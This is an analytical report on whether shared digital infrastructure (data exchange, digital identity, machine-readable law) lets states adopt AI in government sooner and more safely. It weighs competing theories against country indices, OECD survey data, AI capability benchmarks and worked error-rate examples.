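# Does existing digital infrastructure decide which states can use AI in government fastest?

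## What the claim says and which systems it refers to

Governments now use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft letters, search case files, pick out suspicious claims and answer questions from the public. Some do far more of this than others, and rival explanations for the difference include money, skilled staff, political will and the digital systems a state already had. Over the past quarter-century, a number of states built shared systems that let their agencies recognise a person online and look up each other's records, and a few have begun to publish legal rules in a form that a computer can apply. Such systems, together with payment systems, are usually called digital public infrastructure.

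The claim is that a state that already has digital infrastructure will put AI into government work sooner than a state that lacks it, and that its AI will do less harm, because the software can fetch correct records, confirm who is asking and apply rules without guessing at them. The most prominent source is the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly rich democracies. Its report *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) describes AI adoption as "only as strong as the foundations on which it rests". In *Why AI needs digital public infrastructure to deliver for citizens* (2026), an article on the World Economic Forum's site, Boston Consulting Group partners Larson, Pande and Chatterjee argue that AI needs "trusted rails" to reach whole populations. Digital-government officials give similar advice. The lessons from Estonia in *The Annual AI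 Governance Report 2025* (2025), the yearbook of the United Nations telecoms agency, ITU, put digital identity and data exchange second, after having a vision. The Tony Blair Institute's *Delivering AI Impact* advises leaders to avoid multiplying pilots until they have built the foundations. Several of these people built such systems or advise governments on building them, so they are well informed but not entirely neutral.

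None of them says that infrastructure alone decides the order. The OECD's foundations include procurement and a skilled workforce, and the World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026) names local infrastructure, regulation and cultural norms as things that determine what is possible. *The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025), a white paper on governments that work largely through AI agents, lists identity, data exchange and machine-readable rules among the parts such a government needs, but it also says that agents can work around broken processes "without the need to achieve perfect data integration". If so, a state could skip some of the work of building infrastructure. Which statement holds depends a good deal on the kind of AI and on what each layer of the infrastructure does.

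### How the three layers work

A data exchange layer is shared software, plus the rules for using it, that lets one agency securely request a record from another without copying the whole database. The records sit in base registries, each of which is the single authoritative government record of something, such as people, companies or land. Where both exist, agencies can follow what the OECD's *Strengthening digital public infrastructure and data governance* (2026) calls the once-only principle, under which a person gives the state a piece of information once and agencies reuse it.

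The best-known data exchange layer is X-Road, open-source software that Estonia runs under the name X-tee. Suppose that agency A pays parental benefit and needs a child's birth record from agency B, which keeps the population registry. Each organisation runs its own gateway, a "Security Server". According to X-Road's *Data exchange*, the request then travels like this:

1. Agency A's case-handling system sends the request to agency A's Security Server.
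2. That server signs the request, writes it to a log and sends it to agency B's Security Server over an encrypted connection. The two servers must first show each other certificates, so each side has authenticated the other.
3. Agency B's server verifies the request, logs it and passes it to the registry.
4. The registry finds the record and returns it to agency B's server, which signs and logs the reply and sends it back.
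5. Agency A's server verifies and logs the reply and delivers it to the case-handling system.

If any check fails, the exchange stops and agency A's system receives an error message. No central intermediary handles the data, and agency B decides who may access its records. A central server supplies only background settings, such as the list of registered members, and the network can run for hours or days without it.

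Both sides end up with a log of what they sent and received. A time-stamp on each message certifies that the data existed at a certain moment, according to X-Road's technical overview. An organisation can choose not to log the contents of messages, which is tempting when they include personal data. The Nordic Institute for Interoperability Solutions, which develops X-Road, warns in *X-Road Logs Explained* that the log then loses all its value as evidence, because nobody can check a signature without the message it signed.

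The signature matters most here. In RSA, a widely used scheme, the signer picks two secret primes and publishes their product *n* together with a number *e*. The signer also uses the primes to compute a private number *d*, which nobody else has. To sign a message, software first reduces it to a short number *h*, its "hash", which changes if anyone alters the message. The signature *s* is *h*^*d* mod *n*, the remainder after dividing *h*^*d* by *n*. Anyone can verify it by computing *s*^*e* mod *n* and checking that the result is *h*. With the toy primes 3 and 11, *n* is 33, and *e* = 3 goes with *d* = 7. A message with hash 4 gets the signature 4⁷ mod 33 = 16, and the recipient finds that 16³ mod 33 = 4. If someone had altered the message so that its hash was 5, the result would not match. Real keys use an *n* of 600 digits or more, because anyone who could split *n* into its primes could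 work out *d* and forge signatures.

A trusted certification authority confirms that a given public key belongs to a given organisation, so a signature on a birth record lets agency A verify that agency B sent it and that nobody has changed it since. The signature does not show that the record is correct. If a clerk typed the wrong date of birth, X-Road will deliver the wrong date with a valid signature.

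Digital identity is an official way for people to prove who they are online and to sign documents or give consent. A person can log in just to read a file, but a signature binds them to a document. A country may also have a digital identity system that much of its population doesn't use. By the OECD's count, more than 90% of the population uses digital identity in nine member countries, and fewer than half do in twelve.

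Machine-readable law, the remaining layer, means legal rules that the state also publishes as code or structured logic that a computer can apply to a case. Here is a parental benefit rule for an invented state:

```
eligible = (parent.resident
            and child.age_months < 12
            and parent.insured_months >= 6)

benefit = min(2500, max(900, 0.8 * parent.monthly_earnings))
```

A resident with a newborn, eight insured months and earnings of 2,000 a month qualifies, and the benefit is 80% of earnings, or 1,600. The last line also sets a minimum of 900 and a maximum of 2,500. Residence and age come from the population registry, insured months from the social insurance fund, and earnings from the tax authority. Without data exchange, a clerk must type in this information, and the code does little more than the arithmetic.

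For decades, benefit agencies have written rules into their own software, such as Florida's ACCESS and Texas's TIERS. Machine-readable law adds an official version that other agencies and citizens can inspect and run. Ilves and colleagues note that governments still generally publish laws as prose, which they call a "policy gap". Readable code does not guarantee a fair result, however. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment. Anyone can read the rule and it looks neutral, but it may penalise women who took maternity leave.

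### Which AI systems need which layers

"AI in government" covers tools with very different requirements. Rystrøm and colleagues sort them into five classes: hand-coded rules, learned models that experts can inspect, learned models that experts cannot inspect, general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, and agents. They reviewed 91 highly cited papers and found that 41% drew conclusions broader than the system under study could support. People can easily make the same mistake about infrastructure by assuming that what is true of agents is true of every class. This report counts hand-coded rules as part of the infrastructure and groups the other classes into three uses.

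A staff assistant is a general AI tool that officials use to draft, search and summarise. It is the most common use of generative AI in OECD governments. Of 36 countries, 20 report using one, often a commercial product such as Microsoft Copilot. The supplier does the hard engineering, so a ministry can begin with little more than a contract and some training. The assistant is more useful when it can search the agency's own files, but it doesn't need a national identity system or laws written as code.

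A scoring system is a model that ranks or flags people or cases. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, for example, uses a logistic regression on historical child welfare records to give families a risk score from 1 to 20. Such a model needs a long run of records and a reliable way to match records of the same person. A data exchange layer helps to fetch current facts when a new case arrives, but to train the model the agency needs the history of many cases, which it can get from its own archive or from a bulk copy of another agency's database. The people being scored do not need to log in or even know about the model.

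A service agent, an AI system that completes government transactions rather than only answering questions about them, depends much more heavily on existing digital infrastructure. It has to establish who it is acting for, fetch that person's records, apply the rules and record what it did. Ukraine's Diia.AI, which carries out government services through a chat window, is an early example.

| Use of AI | Data exchange | Digital identity | Machine-readable law |
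|---|---|---|---|
| Staff assistant | Optional; helps when searching case files | Staff login is enough | Optional |
| Scoring system | Helpful; bulk copies can stand in for it | Consistent personal number, no citizen login | Optional |
| Service agent | Close to essential | Essential wherever the case is personal | Essential for decisions without an official, unless a model interprets the prose |

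Even all three layers may not be enough for AI agents. Estonia has a national identity and a data exchange layer, yet in May 2026 the Estonian Information System Authority began a two-year, €1 million project to work out what agents still need. The authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* separates an agent's permission to retrieve information from its permission to act, and both from the approval or signature that a person may still have to give. An identity card proves who a person is, but not that the software filing an application has that person's authority to file it.

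The agent may also belong to the citizen instead of the state. Parazzoli and Monge (2026), in *We need "semantic" alignment on AI government agents*, distinguish agents that governments deploy from agents that people send to government websites. They cite RADAR, a World Bank-led benchmark of 166 countries, which found that in every country AI systems can describe public services better than agents can operate them. The gap does not shrink with national wealth, so a rich state with excellent web pages may still offer few services that an agent can operate.

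### One parental benefit claim in two states

In a state with all three layers, the invented rule would work as follows for a mother who earned 2,000 a month. The hospital enters the birth in the population registry. The benefit agency's system detects the entry, fetches her residence, insured months and earnings through the exchange, and runs the code, which calculates a benefit of 1,600. She logs in and finds the offer. She might ask a service agent what would happen if the father took three of the months, and the agent would run the same code on his earnings. Once she signs, the agency pays.

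Ordinary software determined whether she qualified and for how much, and the AI agent only handled the conversation. If the agent misunderstands her, the code still sets the amount, and the signed log shows which records it used.

In a state with none of the layers, she gathers a birth certificate, proof of address and payslips, fills in a form and posts everything. A clerk retypes the figures and looks up the rule in a manual. There is far more work for AI here. Ilves and colleagues expect agents to interpret scanned documents, handwritten notes and inconsistent old databases, which is the kind of material this clerk handles. The agency could buy a tool for this fairly quickly, and might save more time per claim than the first state would. But if the model reads 2,000 as 2,600, the benefit comes out at 2,080, and the agency can't check it against a tax record. The tool also has no independent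 way to tell a forged payslip from a real one. In this example, the layers do more to make the answer correct and checkable than to let the agency start using AI sooner.

The difference is smaller in harder cases. Ilves and colleagues describe a single mother who is not a citizen and gives birth away from her home jurisdiction, with insecure housing and urgent medical needs. She may have no digital identity, and the tax authority may have no earnings on record for her, so the first state has to use paperwork and a clerk. The smoother service is also expensive to build. Estonia has spent millions of euros redesigning services around major life events such as a birth.

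Most states fall between the two cases. More than 80% of OECD countries have a government-wide data-sharing system, but on average only 63% of public institutions have connected to it. Whether a state "has" data exchange can therefore depend on whether its tax authority and benefit agency are both connected.

### What counts as fast, and what counts as safe

Speed can mean the date of first use, the breadth of use across government, or the share of staff or transactions that AI reaches. The date of first use no longer separates rich countries, since 35 of the 36 in the OECD's survey covering 2023 and 2024 already used AI somewhere in government. Breadth still separates them, with seven countries (Chile, Estonia, France, Korea, Latvia, Luxembourg and Norway) using AI in all four areas that the OECD tracks, which are internal processes, public services, policymaking and oversight. But a country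 can cover all four areas with a handful of small systems. Iceland is not among the seven, but its chatbot Askur deals with 90% of the correspondence that citizens send through the central government portal. Iceland therefore trails Latvia on breadth but may well be far ahead on the share of transactions that AI reaches in that channel.

Readiness, meaning how prepared a government is judged to be, can also be confused with adoption, which is actual use. The OECD's measure of AI maturity leans towards readiness because it counts strategies, oversight bodies and transparency rules as well as use. The United Kingdom is consistently among the top performers on that measure, and it too is missing from the seven.

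Safe adoption means use in which errors are rare, visible, open to appeal and corrected. So far, the OECD has mostly counted procedures. Of the 36 countries, 14 require a risk assessment before an AI system goes live, 11 audit systems afterwards, and 8 have a way for citizens to give feedback or complain. These figures show where someone would be likely to notice a mistake, but they don't measure how many mistakes there are. A country that audits its systems will find more errors than one that does not, so it will look worse on a simple count of reported failures.

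Which country looks safer also depends on whether errors are counted per claim or in total. Ilves and colleagues suggest a target of more than 97% accuracy for an agent processing routine benefit claims. In a country with 60,000 parental benefit claims a year, an agent that only just met the target would get about 1,800 wrong. A country that tried a much worse tool on 2,000 claims, with one in ten wrong, would make wrong decisions for 200 families. The first country has a lower error rate but nine times as many people with a wrong decision. One faulty line in coded rules also tends to produce the wrong decision for every family in the same position, although an agency that finds the line can correct all of those cases at once.

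Safety measures can also lower a country's ranking for speed. A ministry that completes a risk assessment before launch will record a later date of first use than one that launches without an assessment and waits for complaints.

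## Why earlier digital systems might or might not decide who goes first

In the parental benefit example, the state without shared systems had more clerical work for AI to take over, while the state with them could more easily get the answer right. This is consistent with at least four theories of who adopts AI first. Digital infrastructure and AI may make each other more useful. Capable models may substitute for infrastructure. A common cause, such as wealth or good administration, may explain both infrastructure and AI adoption. Or early systems may lock states into designs that suit AI badly.

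The complements and substitutes theories differ most on what happens as models improve. Better models widen the lead of states with digital infrastructure if that infrastructure complements AI, but shrink it if models can replace the infrastructure.

### Complements

*General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1995) examines technologies, such as the steam engine and the semiconductor, that many industries use and that keep improving. Innovation by the developers of such a technology makes innovation by its users more valuable, and vice versa, so both can end up waiting for the other. Government agencies face a similar problem. A tax authority that opens its earnings records to other agencies bears the cost, while the benefit agency gets most of the gain, so the connection may never happen unless someone above both of them insists.

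In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson explain that companies adopting a general-purpose technology spend heavily on new procedures, training and reorganised data, and that national accounts miss much of this investment. Measured productivity therefore looks too low in the early years and too high later, when the spending pays off. After adjusting for the uncounted investment that goes with computer hardware and software, they estimate that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official figure. An agency that moves ten of its hundred clerks from processing claims to cleaning up records will likewise process fewer claims this year and more in later years. A state that cleaned up its records in 2005 has already been through this slower period.

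Dacombe's *Can AI Adoption Succeed Without Digital Infrastructure?* applies similar reasoning to the United Kingdom, where a government AI incubator has built dozens of prototypes, including chatbots for consultations and tools for planning applications. Dacombe likens this to building apps before fixing the operating system. Departments still struggle to share data, but the missing infrastructure did not stop the incubator from starting. It may limit how far the tools spread and what they can do, which is what the complements theory predicts most clearly.

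The economists' argument also leaves open which investments matter. For a staff assistant, they are probably training and time to change routines. For a service agent, Liivak (2026), in *Why agent-compatible digital public infrastructure is the next investment governments cannot defer*, lists proof of who is acting, on whose behalf and under what authority, which Liivak argues smarter agents alone cannot supply. Liivak works for Nortal, which builds such systems for governments, but Estonia is also trying to provide this proof through its project on agents. Vota (2026), in *Please Build Social Services for AI Agents That Finish the Job*, suggests that citizens log in once with their national digital identity and give the agent a limited mandate that they can revoke.

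### Substitutes, and the arithmetic of a service agent

An AI model that reads scanned files does part of the job of a data exchange layer. A model that operates old programs through their screens, as a clerk would, can move records between agencies that never connected their systems. A model that rewrites the code of a legacy system (old government software that is hard to change or connect) makes the infrastructure itself cheaper to build. A government can also find other data, as Togo did when it used mobile phone records to identify poor households for cash aid.

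Small errors compound over the steps of a task. Suppose a service agent handles a parental benefit claim in eight steps. It works out what the parent wants, finds the birth record, checks residence, insured months and earnings, applies the rule, explains the result and sends the claim for payment. If each step is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and any wrong step spoils the claim, the claim succeeds with probability *p*^8, or *p*^*n* for *n* steps. With an illustrative *p* of 0.97, that is about 0.78, so more than one claim in five goes wrong. At 0.90 it is about 0.43. To reach the 97% accuracy that Ilves and colleagues suggest for routine claims, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.6% of the time.

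If a state has registries to query and has written the rule in code, ordinary software can do five of the steps in the chain, and the agent only has to understand the request, explain the result and send the claim on. The next table is also illustrative. It assumes that the software makes no errors and that the registries are correct, which makes the digital state look better than it would in practice.

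| Chance that the agent gets each step right | Whole claim right, agent does eight steps | Whole claim right, agent does three steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.997 |

As the agent improves, the difference falls from 30 percentage points to half a point. A minister deciding whether the tool is good enough to launch would soon see little reason to wait for infrastructure, as the substitutes theory predicts. But infrastructure still matters for safety, because even at 0.999 the state without shared systems makes about 2.7 times as many mistakes. With 60,000 claims a year, that is roughly 480 wrong decisions instead of 180.

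Checks can make up some of the difference. If a check catches 80% of wrong steps and a clerk corrects them, *p* rises from 0.97 to 0.994, and the eight-step claim succeeds about 95% of the time. A state with tax records can easily check a payslip against them. A state without them can improve reliability by paying a second person to read the payslip.

The formula also counts a clumsy explanation and a payment to a stranger's account as one wrong step each, though an agency would care far more about preventing the payment. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most failures of AI agents are benign but some are catastrophic.

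### How well current models can stand in for infrastructure

The evidence for substitution is strongest on software. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, or estimates how long they would need, and then fits a curve relating that time to a model's chance of success. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, reported horizons of several working days on tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

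The trend is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that software tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Much claims work takes a clerk minutes, so its length is probably a poor guide to whether a model can do it.

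A 50% success rate is tolerable for rewriting legacy code because the agency can detect failures. It can run last year's claims through the old and new programs, compare the payments and have the model revise the new code until they match. The new program will also reproduce any old mistakes unless someone looks for them. When a model decides new claims, the agency has no right answers to check them against.

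AI models do worse on tasks whose answers nobody can check automatically. METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its researchers could use, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports some progress on that task, with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" when every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. Joining old government databases also takes some judgment that nobody can check automatically, for instance when two registries give different addresses for the same family.

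The figures are also lower in real workplaces. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of AI time horizons with data on the tasks that AI companies' own employees hand to their models. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Faisal puts those internal horizons at about 16 and 9 minutes. Benefit claims are more uniform than these research and engineering tasks, so the shortfall in a benefit office may well be smaller. But when Epoch AI, a research institute, tried six models on its own work, none met its standard for an employee, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

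Reading documents is a separate skill from programming. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions were grouped into sets of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their chance of answering all four variants in a set correctly four times each averaged 85.8%.

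If errors fell at random, a model with 97% accuracy would get 16 answers right in a row only about 61% of the time. The models did better than this because their errors cluster. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try. An agency can therefore process more claims without error than it could if errors were random, but the errors are concentrated on certain people. If a model cannot read one employer's payslips, asking it again will not help, and everyone on that payroll has the same problem.

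Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the models' wrong answers to misperceiving an image. Reading text in images was among the models' weaker skills, though people found it easy. On the strict measure, the top nine models scored 83% to 97% on text-only questions and 64% to 89% on questions with images. Raising the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high added 42 points in mathematics but only 3 in vision. States with digital registries can therefore give models text, while states with paper files need models to read images, which they do less reliably.

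Many of the errors would also be hard to spot. In 40% of the failures, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, much like reading 2,000 as 2,600 on a payslip. Models often gave no warning. Anthropic's hedged in 39% of their failures, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%.

These scores exaggerate everyday error rates because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, and gave the models no tools. Clerks make mistakes too. Human volunteers working with pen and paper got 90.8% of the basic questions right on one try. On the strict measure, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% and Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 18.6%, so a state that can afford only a cheap model gets a much poorer substitute for infrastructure.

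The closest evidence on how well AI agents can use old programs through their screens comes from public websites. Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda's *RADAR* (2026), the 166-country benchmark mentioned earlier, had agents search for each country's birth certificate service and try to reach the login page. Some agents read the page's code and others worked from screenshots, as they would have to with an old program that offers no other access. On average, agents scored 2.37 points lower on a ten-point scale than chatbots that only had to describe services, although the two scores come from different tests. Most countries offered agents no direct machine access. Vota notes that the score for it was zero in 84% of the observations.

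Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues found in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that agents choose similar types of action from one run to the next but vary the order. This can be harmless when an agent is drafting a letter, but it is a real problem if the agent orders a payment before checking the claimant's identity.

### Common cause

Infrastructure may have little effect, and wealth, skilled officials and a strong centre of government may produce both the infrastructure and the AI. Dacombe's own example of success, the British government website GOV.UK, is consistent with this explanation. Between 2010 and 2012, the Government Digital Service merged 1,882 websites into it. That office shared control of departments' IT spending with the Treasury and had the power to stop new services that fell short of its standards. An office with such powers could build a data exchange layer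 and also push an AI tool through every department. So if countries with good shared websites later turned out to use more AI, the websites might not be the reason.

Country data make it hard to separate the effects of existing digital systems from those of effective government. In RADAR, the World Bank's indicator of government effectiveness explains 26% of the differences between countries in how well code-reading agents reach a service, and the United Nations e-government index explains 24%. For chatbots' descriptions of services, the UN index explains more, 69% against 52%. Well-run countries tend to score high on both measures, so the similar results for agents are weak evidence about which one matters.

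The two theories have different policy consequences, however. If the complements theory holds, a government that wants AI sooner should connect its registries. If the common-cause theory holds, it would get more from spending the same money on hiring and training capable officials, and a data exchange layer that donors install in a weak administration would go largely unused.

### Lock-in

Building early may also be a disadvantage. Once a data exchange layer has hundreds of members, changing its design means persuading all of them to update their software, and agencies will put that off while the old design still works. Contracts, laws and staff habits also come to depend on that design. Estonia's X-Road dates from 2001, when engineers could assume that a programmer would decide in advance which records a system requested. An AI agent decides as it works, so it needs a description of each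 service that it can interpret and a permission limited to one task. Estonia is now paying to work out how to add these, whereas a country that starts today can include them in its original design.

RADAR offers some support for the idea that existing digital systems can hold states back. Several states that rank high on the UN index, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, do worse with AI agents than the index predicts, while some poorer West African states do better. Jordan and colleagues blame design choices such as building pages with JavaScript and blocking all automated visitors. But Estonia, which has one of the oldest data exchange layers, ranks first of the 166 states. Websites are also much easier to replace than exchange layers, so this is only weak evidence about the systems most likely to lock states in.

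Lock-in depends on existing systems being expensive to change. If models can rewrite old software cheaply and test the new version against the original, Estonia can modernise for less too, and the newcomer's advantage shrinks. Hundreds of agencies would still have to agree on the changes, and better code doesn't make that easier.

### Telling the theories apart

Comparing staff assistants with service agents can help test whether infrastructure itself speeds up AI adoption, because staff assistants hardly need the three layers. If it does, digital states should be well ahead with service agents but only slightly ahead with staff assistants. If general competence is responsible, they should lead with both. States that got their infrastructure for outside reasons provide another test. Vota observes that donors have left dozens of countries with digital identity systems. If those countries adopt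 service agents no sooner than similar countries without such systems, that would support the common-cause theory.

More than one theory can be true, and the answer may differ by type of AI. The table lists each theory's predictions separately.

| Theory | Staff assistant | Scoring system | Service agent | Digital states' lead as models improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | Slight lead for digital states; training matters more | Moderate lead where agencies can match records | Large lead, in scale and in accuracy | Widens |
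| Substitutes | No lead | Lead shrinks as models extract data from paper files | Late states start almost as soon, but with more errors or more checking by staff | Shrinks |
| Common cause | Well-run states lead, with or without the layers | Well-run states lead | Well-run states lead; donated infrastructure adds little | Follows differences in wealth and skill |
| Lock-in | No lead | Early builders keep old data formats and suppliers | Early builders start first; newer designs may overtake them | May reverse |

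## What country rankings and regressions show

Four indices score states on digital government or readiness for AI, and most cross-country research on the subject uses at least one of them. They cover far more states than case reports can, but none records when a government started to use AI, so the scores alone can't show whether infrastructure brings AI sooner. Some of the indices also share data, so their scores agree more than independent measurements would.

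### What goes into the four indices

The United Nations' E-Government Development Index (EGDI), published every two years, combines scores for online services, telecommunication infrastructure and human capital (mostly schooling). Only the online services score reflects a government's own digital systems, so a state with good schools and fast mobile networks can score fairly well even if its agencies share no records. Korea leads 194 countries in the 2026 edition, according to Xinhua's *Digital government advances worldwide, but gaps persist* (2026). The others in the top ten are Denmark, Singapore, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Iceland, Britain, Estonia, Finland and Australia.

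The GovTech Maturity Index (GTMI) comes closer to measuring the three layers. It covers 197 economies and averages four components: core government systems, online services, citizen engagement, and "enablers" such as strategies, laws and skills. The World Bank's *GovTech Maturity Index 2025* (2025) lists the 48 indicators behind them. They include whether the state has a "government service bus", the Bank's name for a data exchange layer, and whether people use a digital identity for online services. None covers machine-readable law, so no study that relies on the GTMI can test that layer's effect.

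The World Bank's *2025 GovTech Maturity Index Update* draws on a questionnaire that officials in 158 economies filled in themselves. For the other 39, Bank staff looked for public evidence with the help of AI tools. Most answers are some version of yes, planned or no. In 2025, 80 economies reached the top group, including Bhutan, Cabo Verde and Uganda. China and Israel, which did not fill in the questionnaire, were in the group below. Only 46 economies met a stricter indicator, which requires a state to use its data exchange platform and common standards effectively across government. The update warns that the index is "not meant to evaluate an economy's GovTech readiness or performance".

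The OECD's Digital Government Index covers 42 countries and has six dimensions, including how well a government reuses its data and whether it offers shared building blocks to all its agencies. The OECD's *Digital Government Index and Open, Useful and Re-usable Data Index* (2026) says the index benchmarks governments' efforts to lay foundations, so scores reflect policies as well as results. In the 2025 edition, which covers January 2023 to December 2024, Korea scored 0.95 out of 1, Australia 0.88 and Portugal 0.86, against an average of 0.70, according to Global Government Forum's *Korea, Australia and Portugal ranked top for digital government* (2026). The United Kingdom, Norway, Estonia, Ireland and Denmark complete the top eight.

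Until 2024, the Government AI Readiness Index from the consultancy Oxford Insights rated how ready governments were to use AI in public services. For the 2025 edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) broadened this to how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public", using 69 indicators for 195 countries. China rose from 23rd to 8th in that edition. They attribute the rise to growing evidence of China's abilities, but it is hard to tell how much of it is due to the new method.

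Iida and colleagues explain that governments demonstrate "Public Sector Adoption", one of the new index's six pillars, through their e-government delivery, although the name suggests AI use. Kazakhstan scored 73.59 on this pillar, which Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan climbs global AI readiness ranking* attributes to its widespread digital services and e-government platforms. If states with good e-government also score well on this pillar, that is partly because both measures include e-government.

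| Index | Coverage | Data exchange and digital identity | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGDI (UN) | 194 countries | No separate score | No separate score |
| GTMI (World Bank) | 197 economies | An indicator for each | Ethical guidelines for AI |
| Digital Government Index (OECD) | 42 countries | Part of the score | Strategies, oversight, transparency and use |
| AI Readiness Index 2025 (Oxford Insights) | 195 countries | Indirectly, through data flows and e-government delivery | The main subject |

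### Shared data and automatic correlation

The GTMI includes all three parts of the EGDI, plus the UN's E-Participation Index and a cybersecurity index from ITU. *Data Critique*, a commentary on Oxford Insights' 2024 index, lists the EGDI's telecommunication score and a GTMI indicator among the index's sources. A country's scores on all three indices can therefore rise when more households get broadband, even if its government has done nothing with AI.

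An index that includes a borrowed score will correlate with that score even if the rest of the index is unrelated to it. If the borrowed score has weight *w*, the rest has weight 1 − *w*, and the two parts are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the index correlates with the borrowed score at *w*/√(*w*² + (1 − *w*)²). The correlation is 0.11 at a weight of 10%, 0.32 at 25%, and 0.71 at 50%.

If every indicator within a GTMI component counted equally, the three EGDI parts would make up about 6% of the GTMI, or about 10% with the E-Participation Index included. The true share is probably higher because the World Bank gives outside indicators a high weight. Even so, these shared indicators alone would produce only a weak correlation. The stronger reason for the indices to agree is that they measure similar things in separate surveys. For instance, the World Bank counts online portals, tax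 filing and electronic payments, and the UN also scores online services.

The infrastructure scores also partly reflect AI use. The OECD's index gives points for using AI in government, and the OECD names the use and governance of AI as one reason scores rose after 2023. The index would therefore correlate positively with AI use even if data exchange and digital identity made no difference.

### Which governments use AI

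The OECD's survey of member governments is more useful here because it counts actual use. The table's "2025" column refers to the survey covering 2023 and 2024.

| Area of government work | Countries using AI, 2023 | Countries using AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal processes | 23 of 33 (70%) | 31 of 36 (86%) |
| Public services | 22 of 33 (67%) | 27 of 36 (75%) |
| Policymaking | 11 of 33 (33%) | 13 of 36 (36%) |
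| Oversight and accountability | Not measured | 12 of 36 (33%) |

The later survey added Greece, Slovakia and Switzerland. Even if all three use AI for internal processes, the share of the original 33 countries that do so rose from 70% to at least 85%. The number using AI in policymaking rose by two, and both could be countries new to the survey, so use among the original 33 may not have grown.

Because 35 of the 36 countries use AI in at least one of the four areas, the overall figure cannot show which were fastest. Splitting the countries into halves by quality of infrastructure would give 18 that use AI in one half and 17 in the other, a gap of less than six percentage points, whatever effect infrastructure has.

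Suppose that each year, among states that haven't yet used AI, 30% of those with shared digital systems start using it, compared with 20% of those without. After three years, 66% of the states with shared systems and 49% of the others use AI. After fifteen years, the figures are 99.5% and 96.5%. Shared systems raise the yearly adoption rate by the same amount throughout, but a survey in year fifteen would find little difference between the two groups.

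Seven of the 36 countries use AI in all four areas. Of these, Estonia, Korea and Norway are also in the top eight of the OECD's digital government ranking, while Chile, France, Latvia and Luxembourg are not. The rest of the top eight, Australia, Portugal, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Denmark, do not use AI in every area. Seven countries drawn at random would include an average of 1.6 from the top eight, and three or more about 17% of the time. The overlap is in the direction the claim predicts, but it could easily be luck, and the index awards points for AI use, which makes an overlap more likely.

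Other rankings give different results. Only two of the seven, Estonia and Korea, are in the UN's 2026 top ten. Three (Estonia, France and Korea) are in the top five of the OECD's open data index, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time. Open data might help governments use AI, but checking enough rankings would turn up a match like this by chance.

The United States and Germany did not take part in the survey. The United States ranks first on Oxford Insights' index but has no national digital identity. Germany is rich but has been slow to adopt electronic identity, as Amaral, Naranjo-Zolotov and Bação note in *Unequal AI readiness* (2026). If both governments use AI widely, they are strong counterexamples to the claim, but if they lag behind smaller and better connected states, they support it.

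The OECD concludes that AI use "expands most rapidly where foundations are strong", but its evidence mostly compares types of work rather than countries. Governments use AI more for sorting documents and managing workflows, where data are available and procedures are standard, than for policymaking, where the stakes are higher and the data harder to combine. This is plausible, but it does not show that countries with strong foundations started before others, since both Estonia and a much less digital state could begin with document sorting.

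### Comparing countries with each other and with themselves

Regressions can use all the differences between countries instead of a cut-off such as the top eight. Zakharkina (2025), in *Does Government AI Readiness Improve Good Governance?*, studied 97 countries from 2021 to 2024 with the equation

*y*ᵢₜ = *βx*ᵢₜ + *α*ᵢ + *γ*ₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

Here *y*ᵢₜ is the score of country *i* in year *t* on the Chandler Good Government Index, which runs from 0 to 1, and *x*ᵢₜ is its score on Oxford Insights' AI readiness index. The country fixed effect, *α*ᵢ, absorbs the country's characteristics that stay the same over the four years, such as its legal tradition. The year effect, *γ*ₜ, absorbs changes common to all countries, and *ε*ᵢₜ is what remains. The coefficient *β* shows whether a country's governance improves when its own readiness rises by more than usual.

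Within countries, ten more points of readiness went with a governance score about 0.008 lower, a difference Zakharkina could not distinguish from zero. In a "random effects" model, which also uses differences between countries, ten more points went with a score 0.039 higher. So well-governed countries tend to be ready for AI, but countries that became readier did not become measurably better governed within four years, which fits the common-cause theory.

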